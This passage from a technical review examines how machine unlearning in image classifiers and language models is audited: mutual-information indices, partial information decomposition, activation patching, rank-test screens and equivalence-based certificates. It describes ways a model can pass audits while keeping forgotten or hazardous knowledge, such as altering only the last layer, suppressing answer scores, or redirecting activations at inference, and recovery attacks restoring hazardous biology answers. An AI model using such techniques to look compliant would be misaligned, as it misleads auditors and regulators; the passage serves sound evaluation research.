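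Attack length did matter for another method, which *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents as almost irreversible. After the model had unlearned facts on five topics, an attacker retrained it on two of them and tested it on 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. An auditor who stopped at 200 steps would have reported an accuracy of 5% instead of 15%.

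## Two audits that put a number on what remains

Retraining tests count the answers an unlearned model recovers. Two other audits estimate how much information about the forget set remains in the model's activations, and compare that estimate with those for the original model and a retrained reference model. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, use a neural critic to audit image classifiers. Goel and colleagues use logistic regressions to audit language models.

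### Changing only the last layer

Jeon and colleagues first showed that a model can easily pass tests of its outputs alone. Their classifier, a ResNet-18, sorts the photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and the task was to make it forget one class. They trained only the last layer, teaching it to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity so that the model would never choose that class. They call this method head distillation.

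Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while five published unlearning methods took about 30 to 60 times as long. The altered model misclassified every image of the forgotten class, as the retrained reference did. In a membership test, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in the training data, head distillation came closer to the reference than any of the five methods. Yet the activations reaching the last layer were identical to the original model's, so the earlier layers had lost no information.

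Some published methods had a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues froze each unlearned model, gave it a new last layer and trained that layer on 2% of the data, or about 1,000 photographs. The retrained reference model recognised at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class, while three of the unlearned models recognised more than 82%. One was SALUN, which fine-tunes the weights most relevant to the forget set, partly on random labels.

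### The Information Difference Index

To measure what output tests miss, Jeon and colleagues use a label $Y$ that records whether an image belongs to the forget set. At each layer $\ell$, they estimate the mutual information between this label and the activations of the unlearned model ($Z^u_\ell$), the original model ($Z^o_\ell$) and the retrained reference ($Z^r_\ell$). The Information Difference Index (IDI) is

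$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\big[\hat I(Z^u_\ell;Y)-\hat I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell\big[\hat I(Z^o_\ell;Y)-\hat I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\big]},$$

where the hats mark estimates. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations reveal as much about the label as the original's, and 0 means as much as the reference's. Jeon and colleagues call a negative score over-unlearning.

The estimates come from InfoNCE, which gives low values when its critic is weak. For each layer, the critic is a copy of the remaining layers, restarted from random weights, plus a projection that turns their output into a vector. The critic learns to match each image's vector to one of two learned vectors, one for each value of the label. Jeon and colleagues use only the last few blocks of layers, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in earlier blocks.

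| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 (one class) | IDI, ImageNet (five classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SALUN | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it doesn't change the measured layers. On CIFAR-10, SALUN and random labelling also score high, and a new last layer easily recovered the forgotten class from both. This agreement is good evidence that the index detects failed unlearning. SCRUB, which trains the model to imitate the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set, looks complete on CIFAR-10 but leaves about half the gap on ImageNet. A low score on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method works on another.

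A low score can also come from general damage. EU-10, which retrains the last ten layers from scratch, reduced test accuracy on ImageNet to 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the reference. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) cite this case in the longer version of the paper when they warn against judging a model by the index alone.

### What the difference leaves unbounded

Each estimate in the index is a lower bound on average, but the index subtracts estimates from one another, so it can be too high or too low, as with the difference of entropies.

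Suppose the original and unlearned models each carry 0.45 bits about the label and the reference carries 0.35, so the true index is 1. If unlearning has rearranged the activations so that the critic detects only 0.35 bits in the unlearned model, the estimated index is 0. Now suppose the unlearned model carries 0.35 bits, like the reference, so the true index is 0. If the critic detects only 0.30 bits in the reference, the estimated index is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33.

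Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal such errors. Across five trials on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only 0.012 for SALUN and 0.006 for COLA. But every trial uses the same kind of critic, which can miss the same information each time.

The score also depends on the choice of reference. A developer who could retrain without the forget set would not need unlearning, so Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when no retrained one exists. Using EU-10 as the reference raises COLA's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.010 to 0.266. The ranking of methods stays the same because changing the reference only shifts and rescales the scores. The scores can therefore be used to choose between methods, but a certificate needs a score that means the same thing whichever reference is used.

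### COLA and the critic that scores it

COLA ("collapse and align") is Jeon and colleagues' own unlearning method. It first trains all but the final classification layers on the retain set, pulling images of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. As the clusters tighten, images of the forgotten class fall into the clusters of other classes. COLA then trains the whole network to classify the retain set. On CIFAR-10, this took about 5 minutes, compared with 155 for full retraining. Test accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the reference.

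The first step uses a contrastive loss, as does the critic behind the index. For an image $i$ and another image $p$ of the same class, COLA minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is an image's activation vector and $\tau$ is a constant. InfoNCE also takes inner products, compares the one for a matching pair with the others in the batch, and tries to make it stand out. COLA therefore arranges activations by the same kind of similarity that the critic later uses to read them. This could hide the forgotten class from such a critic more thoroughly than from other readers.

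The concern is milder than for networks trained against a probe, because COLA doesn't train against the critic and never uses the forget set. Jeon and colleagues also report two results that don't depend on InfoNCE. With a newly trained last layer, the COLA model recovered about as little of the forgotten class as the reference did. An attack on the activations identified forgotten images with 92.3% success for the COLA model, compared with 94.9% for the reference and almost 100% for the original model. Retraining the whole COLA network would be a harder test.

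### Splitting the information between two models

The index compares models by subtraction. Goel and colleagues want to know how much of what the unlearned model reveals is the same information that the base model revealed before unlearning. They use partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a label into four parts. Let $B$ and $U$ be the base and unlearned models' activations on the same text, and let $Y$ record whether the text belongs to the forget set. Information is redundant if either source gives it, unique if only one source gives it, and synergistic if it takes both, as in the xor example. The parts satisfy

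$$\begin{aligned}
I(Y;B)&=I^B_{\text{uniq}}+I_\cap,\\
I(Y;U)&=I^U_{\text{uniq}}+I_\cap,\\
I(Y;B,U)&=I^B_{\text{uniq}}+I^U_{\text{uniq}}+I_\cap+I_{\text{syn}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Goel and colleagues call $I^B_{\text{uniq}}$ unlearned knowledge, because only the base model has it, and the redundant part $I_\cap$ residual knowledge. Even if all three totals on the left are known, three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. They define the residual through two predictors, $f_1$ for the base model and $f_2$ for the unlearned model, which must always agree:

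$$I_\cap=H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\big[L(f_1)+L(f_2)\big]\quad\text{subject to } f_1(B)=f_2(U).$$

Here $L$ is cross-entropy. In practice, the predictors are logistic regressions on each model's final hidden layer, and a disagreement penalty with weight $\beta$ replaces the strict condition.

The audit used TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. The table gives the paper's results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and adds the sum of the two parts. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model trained only on the retain set.

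| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO has nearly twice RMU's residual. A test of outputs would not have shown this difference.

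### Residuals as a warning sign

Goel and colleagues also checked whether models with higher residuals are easier to attack. They used two of the recovery tests by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on a few harmless samples and removing a direction from the activations. Across the three model families, the residual's correlation with attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for direction removal. A standard membership test had weaker correlations in every case, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for direction removal.

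These results support using the audit to flag models for further work. But even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in attack success unexplained, and one of 0.45 leaves 80%, so a model with a low residual may still be easy to attack.

They also use the two predictors to decide which questions a deployed model should decline. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the predictors for the base and unlearned models assign to "this text belongs to the forget set", the risk score is

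$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,\big(1-|p_1-p_2|\big).$$

For a question about one forgotten author, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.85 and the score is 0.82, so the model declines to answer. For a question about another, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.17 and the score is only 0.12, so the model answers. Declining high-risk questions raised the RMU model's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general usefulness only from 0.51 to 0.49. However, computing $p_1$ requires running the base model, which still holds the deleted data, on every question. Someone who downloads the unlearned model can also leave the filter out.

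### A residual of zero is not a certificate

Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual near zero could serve as a certificate, and they describe the audit as suited to a regulator who needs "verifiable proof of data removal". In their limitations section, they withdraw most of this by disclaiming guarantees and calling the estimate a lower bound. They argue that a lower bound is "a practical strength" because a high value is enough to fail a model. This is correct for detecting failed unlearning, but it doesn't help certify that unlearning succeeded.

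The definition of the residual can also miss information that the unlearned model still carries. Suppose the base model's activations reveal a balanced label perfectly, and the unlearned model's reveal it except for a random error 1% of the time. The unlearned model then carries 0.92 bits about the label. But the definition uses predictors that must always agree, and because the two models sometimes point to different answers, these predictors have to give the same prediction for every text. Their best prediction is 50% for each answer, so the residual is exactly zero. The audit would count the base model's entire bit as unlearned, although an attacker could read the label from the unlearned model 99% of the time. Another definition of redundancy from Goel and colleagues gives 0.92 bits for the same example.

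The penalty they use in practice reduces this problem but makes the result depend on $\beta$. With no penalty, the estimate in the example is 0.96 bits, which is more than the unlearned model carries, so it is not a lower bound. As $\beta$ grows, the estimate falls towards zero. An auditor could therefore get almost any value between 0 and 0.96 bits by choosing $\beta$, without changing either model.

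Goel and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to argue that an accurate probe proves that information remains. Their conclusion is right, but their version of the inequality gives no useful bound for a yes/no label. The argument needs the binary form, which shows that if a probe is right 90% of the time on a balanced label, at least 0.53 bits of information about that label remain.

### Sums that should be equal

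The published numbers are also inconsistent. By the first equation of the decomposition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to $I(Y;B)$, the information in the base model. This sum should be the same for every method because the base model predates any unlearning. On Llama, it rises from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, and rounding could explain only about 0.01 bits of discrepancy in each sum. If $I(Y;B)$ has a single value, at most one of the five sums can be right.

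The same drift appears in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Goel and colleagues report, including smaller models and the MUSE benchmark. The sum is 0.21 to 0.36 bits higher for RMU than for gradient ascent. Random error would be unlikely to make RMU's sum the largest all eight times.

The appendix describes how they trained the pair of logistic regressions for the residual, and the main text says they derived the unique part from the decomposition's equations. If they had subtracted each residual from one estimate of $I(Y;B)$, the sums would match exactly. They may have subtracted it from the joint information $I(Y;B,U)$ instead, which would count anything found only in the unlearned model, or only in the combination, as unlearned knowledge. The joint information can differ between methods, and RMU might well increase it, because its training pushes the activations for all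 forgotten texts towards the same point and so gives them a shared feature. Or they may have re-estimated the base model's information for each method, using a predictor that had to agree with the unlearned model's.

The residuals could be accurate if the error affects only the other column. But the Llama sums differ by as much as 0.26 bits, more than three times RMU's residual of 0.08. Until someone explains that difference, even the claim that RMU leaves little information for logistic regressions to recover is uncertain.

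### Recognising a subject and knowing it

Both audits mainly measure how well a model's activations indicate whether an input belongs to the forget set. Someone who has never studied virology can still tell that a paper is about viruses, and activations can likewise indicate a text's subject even if the model lacks knowledge of that subject.

Jeon and colleagues' retrained reference model never trained on the forgotten class, yet an attack on its activations identified forgotten images with 94.9% success. With one class in ten forgotten, the label marking whether an image belongs to that class has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Jeon and colleagues plot their estimates on a scale from 0.30 to 0.45, presumably in bits, since the label's entropy is only 0.325 nats. If so, even the reference model's activations would carry most of the label's information.

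An untrained network with random weights scored −1.281 on the index. Such a low score makes sense if the index measures learning, since the network has learned nothing about the forgotten class, but not if it measures mutual information. By the reasoning that Pimentel and colleagues applied to text, each model's mutual information with the label would normally equal the label's full entropy, whether the model was untrained, original, unlearned or retrained. The index computed from the true values would then be zero divided by zero. The index actually compares how easily one kind of critic can extract the label from each model.

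*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's activations preserve its input. The proof concerns the final hidden state at the last word or word fragment of a prompt. For two different prompts, the squared distance between these states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore avoid the exceptional set with probability one, and the paper also shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state.

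The proof requires certain conditions, such as smooth activation functions, and its result can fail when numbers are rounded. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at every position. It tries possible words one at a time until the computed state matches the observed one.

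The figure of 0.002 bits for the retrained model is what two logistic regressions managed to extract together, not an upper bound on what its hidden states reveal about the label. If it were an upper bound, no reader could tell forgotten authors' questions from retained ones with more than about 53% accuracy on a balanced set. But a TOFU question usually names the author it is about, and a reader who recovers the question from the hidden states and has a list of the forgotten authors can classify it correctly whenever it includes the name. The hidden states therefore reveal almost everything about the label, even though the retrained model has no knowledge of the forgotten authors.

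The mismatch can also make a model look safer than it is. RMU has the lowest residual in all of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, but recovery tests restored nearly all of an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions. The models in the two sets of tests had learned different material, so the results don't conflict directly, but they show why a low score for recognising forgotten text can't replace a test of the model's answers.

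Testing knowledge requires a label that the prompt doesn't determine, such as the answer to a question. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, come closer to this. They run the original model on a TOFU question, replace its hidden states at one layer with those of another model, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Let $\Delta^r_\ell$ be the fall at layer $\ell$ when the states come from a retrained reference, and $\Delta^u_\ell$ the fall when they come from the unlearned model. Their score is

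$$\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^r_\ell\,\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\Delta^u_\ell/\Delta^r_\ell)\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^r_\ell},$$

summed over the layers where the reference causes a noticeable fall. A score of 1 means that the original model gets no more help from the unlearned model's states than from the reference's. A score of 0 means that the answer is still fully readable.

In one example, applying the model's output layer directly to the hidden states suggested that unlearning had erased 80% of the answer, "historical fiction", but the patching score was 0.21. The original model's later layers could still use states that the output layer alone could not decode. Patching also decodes the states in only one way, through those later layers, and Lee and colleagues caution against treating the score as an absolute guarantee. They suggest 0.77 as the boundary between models that have the knowledge and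 models that don't. In their comparison of one model from each of eight methods, RMU scored 0.667 and came fifth.

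## A certificate that was tested on models with known answers

Testing a threshold, such as the 0.77 suggested for activation patching, requires models whose knowledge is already known. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built such models by planting invented facts in small open models and training matching reference models that never saw those facts. They then tested both groups against their own criteria for successful unlearning, and some of the criteria failed almost every reference model.

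### Planted facts and a matched reference

The study covers nine models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2 families. Yang and Yeung used five random seeds for each model, for a total of 45 settings. In each setting, they continued training the base model on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. This produced the injected model, which knows all eight facts. They trained the retrained reference the same way but left out the four facts to forget. They included facts to keep so that restoring the base model would not count as a solution, since it would erase those facts too.

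The study produced 820 unlearned candidates from the injected models. Gradient ascent and NPO make the answers to the forget questions less likely, and KL reversion trains the model to respond to those questions as the base model would. Two other methods edit the weights more directly. Task-vector negation subtracts the weight changes from learning the forget facts, and masking sets selected weights to zero.

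### Matching the reference on familiar wording

Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely its output probabilities match those of a retrained reference model. Yang and Yeung examined a version of this test that uses only wordings from the injection or the unlearning. They call it the trained-probe criterion, and "probe" here means a test question, not a small predictor.

Candidates that this criterion rated adequate still knew the facts when the questions were new. On paraphrases that no training step had used, their loss on the forgotten answers averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, with a confidence interval of 2.48 to 3.16. A gap of that size corresponds to a factor of about 17 in probability. (These nats measure a difference in loss, not mutual information.)

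Gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion mostly suppressed the phrasings they trained on, much as adversarial training hides an attribute from the one probe it trains against. The weight-editing methods made the models forget facts across phrasings, but also damaged facts the models were meant to keep.

Yang and Yeung nevertheless use the trained-probe criterion to argue that methods which restore earlier behaviour, such as KL reversion, are better than gradient ascent and NPO. Their later tests weaken the case for KL reversion, which kept so much reworded knowledge that none of its candidates received a certificate.

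### How the held-out screen works

The screen looks for leftover knowledge without using the retrained reference. For each fact $i$, it takes the candidate's loss on the right answer, averaged over held-out paraphrases, and subtracts the base model's loss on the same paraphrases:

$$\Delta_i = L_{\text{candidate}}(i) - L_{\text{base}}(i).$$

It does this for the four forgotten facts and for 16 comparison facts, which are invented facts of the same type that no model has seen.

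Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 nats on a forgotten fact and 8 nats on a comparison fact, and the candidate has losses of 6.5 and 8.3. The shifts are −2.5 and +0.3. The candidate assigns the forgotten answer a much higher probability than the base model does, with no such increase for the comparison answer, so it has probably kept some knowledge of the forgotten fact. Subtracting the base model's loss corrects for one fact being easier to guess than another. General damage to the model should raise the loss on both kinds of fact, so comparing the shifts keeps that damage from being mistaken for forgetting.

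The screen then ranks all 20 shifts and applies a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the forgotten facts rank lower than chance would explain. If they do, the screen excludes the candidate. Because it tests 16 or 20 candidates in each setting, it also applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

### Enough comparison facts to reject anything

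With too few comparison facts, a rank test can't reject any model, even one that knows everything. If nothing remains of $m$ forgotten facts, they are equally likely to occupy any $m$ places in a ranking with $n$ comparison facts. The most damning result, in which they take the $m$ lowest places, is one arrangement out of $\binom{m+n}{m}$, so the test's smallest possible p-value is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. With $K$ candidates and an error rate of $\alpha$, Holm's correction requires the most extreme p-value to be at most $\alpha/K$. The screen can therefore exclude a candidate only if

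$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

For 20 candidates and a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 400. Four forgotten facts and four comparison facts have only 70 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1.4%, which is low enough for a single candidate but not for one of 20. When Yang and Yeung ran the screen with four comparison facts, it excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 arrangements, and the screen excluded 498 candidates, 238 of which had the lowest p-value the test can produce.

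The principle predates unlearning. *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* describes a procedure by Tarone that treats a hypothesis as untestable if even its smallest possible p-value is above the threshold. An auditor can easily make a rejection possible by using more comparison facts, which need no training. Eight would have been enough here, but this doesn't ensure that the screen will detect small amounts of remaining knowledge.

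### The screen on models with known answers

To validate the screen, Yang and Yeung set aside six question templates and used them only once, on models built so that their knowledge was known in advance.

| Model | Knowledge of the forgotten facts | Settings in which the screen accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected model | Intact | 0 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | Never learned | 44 of 45 |
| Router | Intact in one of its two parts | 10 of 45 |
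| Injected model with suppressed answers | Intact | 28 of 45 |

The first two rows are very good results for a screen, but 45 settings are too few to rule out occasional misses. Even if the settings were independent, catching the injected model in all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6.4%. If only the nine models are counted as independent, that limit rises to 28%.

The router sends any question that names a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the injected model. The screen usually caught the router because its shifts are exactly zero on forgotten facts, which the base model answers, while its losses on comparison facts have moved slightly because of the injected model's extra training.

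The model with suppressed answers is the injected model with 10 subtracted from its scores for the forgotten answers. The screen can't reject a model for giving the right answer too low a probability, so it accepted this one in most settings. Yang and Yeung added further checks, including one that the loss on forgotten facts is close to the reference's. In 12 of the 45 settings, the model passed every check that doesn't involve retraining. Retraining would have exposed it, because it relearns the facts almost at once. Anyone who downloaded its weights could also remove the subtraction.

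The penalty was the same in every setting, and in those 12 it happened to bring the loss close to the reference's. A developer who adjusted the penalty for each model could probably pass more often. Yang and Yeung did not test an adversary who adapts to the criteria, and they limit their claims to models that ordinary unlearning methods produce.

### Thresholds that the reference itself fails

The first version of the certificate combined the screen with two fixed thresholds. The candidate's loss on the facts to keep had to be at most 0.5 nats, and so did its divergence from the injected model in a round-trip test. In this test, the auditor teaches the candidate the forgotten facts again, then compares it with the injected model on the kept facts and ordinary text. Relearning should lead back to the injected model if unlearning removed only the forgotten facts, but the two should still differ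 if it did other damage.

Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the requirements. The retrained reference, the model that successful unlearning is supposed to reproduce, met them in only 1 of 45 settings, so the candidates' low pass rate doesn't show that almost every unlearning method fails. The reference passed the screen in 43 settings, the test of kept facts in 11 and the round trip in 7.

The thresholds were too strict for models of this kind. The injected model had learned the facts to keep and had undergone no unlearning, but its median loss on them was 1.20 nats, so it met the limit in only 4 settings. It also failed its own round trip in 31 settings, because further training on facts it already knew moved it away from its starting point, and longer training moved it further. After 15 steps, models from three families were still within 0.5 nats of their starting points, but the OLMo-2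 model was never that close.

These errors were in the safe direction, because the certificate rejected good models rather than passing bad ones. But an auditor without a retrained reference could not have noticed them.

### Failing to find knowledge is not showing equivalence

Passing the screen shows only that the test didn't detect remaining knowledge in the candidate. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. To show that a difference is negligible, a researcher can use two one-sided tests, first stating how large a difference would matter and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the method succeeds when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely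 within the stated limits. In drug testing, for example, two versions of a medicine count as equivalent if that interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25.

Yang and Yeung applied this method to the 322 candidates that passed the screen, with a limit of 0.93 nats. Only 28% passed the equivalence test. The median gap between forgotten and comparison facts was 1.93 nats, about twice the limit.

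The other 72% did not necessarily still know the facts. Gaps count in both directions, so some candidates failed because they gave the forgotten answers too little probability, and with only four facts per model, some results may be inconclusive. But a loss that is far too high doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, as the model with suppressed answers shows.

For the main score in *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) compare an unlearned model with a retrained one using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They treat a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting, but small samples also tend to give high p-values. The smallest version of the benchmark deletes two authors, or 40 questions, and at that size the test misses gaps of up to roughly 30 percentage points.

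A method that deletes nothing can therefore get an excellent score. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the weights unchanged and rotate the activations whenever a question resembles the material to be forgotten. With two authors to forget, their 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a p-value of 0.77, far above the benchmark's threshold of 0.05. With ten authors, the p-value was 0.0014. They attribute part of such drops to the larger sample, which gives the test more statistical power. They also say that the knowledge stays in the weights and that anyone with access to the weights can recover the original model.

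More data would not fix the test, because exact equality is the wrong standard. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) found that every approximate unlearning method it tried produced a distribution detectably different from the retrained model's, but noted that this doesn't necessarily mean unlearning failed. An equivalence test avoids this problem by allowing a specified amount of difference. Such tests are new to unlearning research. According to *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), researchers typically judge by eye whether two results are similar.

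### A recalibrated certificate that can abstain

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on how much retrained models differ from one another. They retrained the reference three times in one setting per family and compared the losses on individual facts. They set each family's tolerance $\delta$ to the 90th percentile of these differences, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93.

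To qualify for the new certificate, a candidate must pass the screen, and its median shift on the forgotten facts must be within $\delta$ of the reference's. Its loss on the facts to keep and its round-trip divergence may each exceed the injected model's by at most $\delta$ minus a margin for noise. The certificate abstains if no candidate qualifies or if there are too few comparison facts for the screen to reject anything.

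The certificate passed 38 candidates across 15 settings and abstained in the other 30 settings. In those 15 settings, the chosen candidate's loss on forgotten facts differed from the reference's by an average of 0.80 nats, compared with 5.17 nats for the candidate selected by the usual trained-probe criterion. Yang and Yeung caution that the 0.80 figure is partly circular, since the certificate selects for closeness on this measure. The 5.17 figure doesn't have this problem and is serious evidence against the trained-probe criterion.

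The certificate's weak point is its tolerance. Of the 38 certified candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose retrained references differed most. Qwen's tolerance of 2.92 nats is larger than the 2.82-nat gap that discredited the trained-probe criterion, so only the screen could reject a Qwen model with that much leftover knowledge. When the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, was applied to every family, only 4 candidates in 4 settings qualified. Noisier retraining widens the tolerance and makes the test easier to pass, whereas noisier data make an ordinary equivalence test harder to pass. Tomek and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance by what would matter in practice, which for a hazardous fact means how much the leftover knowledge would help an attacker.

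Three retraining runs per family are also few for estimating a 90th percentile. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 copies of each image classifier and unlearned each copy ten times. For most methods, results varied more between trained copies than between unlearning runs on the same copy. With $I$ trained copies and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

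$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

so more unlearning runs cannot make up for a lack of trained copies. The five seeds per model in Yang and Yeung's study are a real strength by this standard. But a method's good average over many copies says little about the one copy that a developer releases.

The recalibrated certificate also needs the retrained reference, both to compare forgotten facts and to set its tolerance, and a developer who relies on unlearning normally doesn't have one. All the results come from models with under two billion parameters, each made to forget four invented facts. Removing a field such as virology from a large model is a much larger task.

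### Facts that other facts imply

Unlike most real knowledge, invented facts aren't implied by anything else in the training data. A model that never learned them should do about as badly on them as on any other unseen invented facts, so comparison facts show how a model performs without the knowledge. This doesn't work on TOFU, where the retrained model's loss is about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten authors, while the loss on comparable questions that no model has seen is about 8. Training on the retained authors evidently teaches a model enough about TOFU's style to make the forgotten answers easier to predict. The screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds because no reasonable amount of forgetting could raise their loss to 8 nats.

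Yang and Yeung state this as a theorem about auditors who have no retrained reference. Let $\tau^*$ be the reference's loss on the forgotten facts, which marks adequate forgetting. Let $X$ be what the auditor can observe: every candidate's loss on the forgotten facts, the distribution of losses on comparison facts, and the round-trip results. Under two assumptions, a rule that always selects an adequate candidate from $X$ exists if and only if $X$ determines $\tau^*$, meaning $\tau^*=g(X)$ for some function $g$.

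If $X$ determines $\tau^*$, the auditor discards every candidate whose loss on the forgotten facts is below $g(X)$ and selects the remaining one with the best round-trip result. One assumption is that this candidate is close enough to the reference. For the other direction, suppose that $X$ is the same in two worlds but $\tau^*$ differs because the retained data imply the forgotten fact in only one of them. The auditor sees the same evidence in both worlds, so it selects the same candidate. The other assumption is that no candidate is adequate in both worlds, so the selection must be wrong in one of them.

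The result depends heavily on that second assumption, because if the two values of $\tau^*$ are close, one candidate could well be adequate in both worlds. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that both assumptions are strong, and that the theorem doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the weights or who know how the developer trained the model. The theorem also concerns choosing the best of several candidates, which is a weaker task than certifying that one model lacks knowledge.

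An auditor can estimate whether a fact is inferable by taking the base model's loss on the fact when the prompt includes the supporting evidence, and subtracting the injected model's loss. A difference near zero means the evidence alone is nearly enough to infer the fact. In 25 tests with facts that were inferable to varying degrees, the estimate's rank correlation with the true value was 0.97. But the auditor must know which evidence supports each fact.

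Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model retrained without the hazardous data would not rule out hazardous facts that can be inferred from the retained data. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that such a reference is not a gold standard, partly because the retained data may contain information related to the forgotten data. If ordinary biology implies a dangerous fact, an unlearned model could match the reference perfectly and still be dangerous.

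Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose the stricter goal of deep unlearning, in which nobody can deduce the forgotten fact from what the model retains. In their example, unlearning removes the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but leaves two facts from which it can be deduced, that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. They tested four unlearning methods on four language models, using facts about invented families. The methods either left enough to deduce the target fact or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

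Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on facts about Harry Potter characters. They scored how far it weakened the chains of facts that imply each target, from 0 (no change) to 1 (fully broken). When they unlearned only the targets in Gemma4-31B, using a version of NPO that also trains on retained data, the score was 0.39. Unlearning every supporting fact they had found raised the score to almost 1, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20% of questions about neighbouring facts. When they unlearned just enough supporting facts to cut every known chain, the score was 0.58 and the model kept its original answer to 84% of those questions.

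These scores depend on finding the chains. The search found no valid chain for 7% of the targets in Gemma and 4% in Qwen3.5-27B, although a graph of relations built from the novels contained at least one chain for every target.

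## Bounds that come from how the model was trained

An auditor who has only the finished model must rule out the possibility that a reader nobody has tried could extract the hazardous knowledge. The developer can instead limit what information reaches the weights during training.

### A zero that needs no probe

Take again the two worlds in which the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the year, $R$ the text the developer keeps for training, and $\theta$ the trained weights. Training uses only $R$ and random numbers unrelated to $Y$, so the data processing inequality gives

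$$I(Y;\theta)\le I(Y;R).$$

If the developer leaves out every document that differs between the two worlds, $R$ is the same in both. The right-hand side is then zero, so the weights contain no information about $Y$. This is a true upper bound, and it requires no probe, critic or sample of activations. Like any upper bound on the weights, it covers every prompt and every reader. It also still holds after any later change to the weights that adds no information about $Y$, such as compression or fine-tuning on unrelated text.

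Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) state a formal version in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They draw a safe and a harmful dataset independently and filter out the harmful one completely, so the mutual information between it and the weights is zero. They caution that this mutual information measures dependence on one dataset. Safe data can still teach much of what a harmful task requires.

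The argument fails if the filter misses a document, if the remaining text implies the fact (a problem even for a retrained reference), or if the fact gets in by another route, such as text generated by a model that was trained on the removed documents.

### The cost of a missed document

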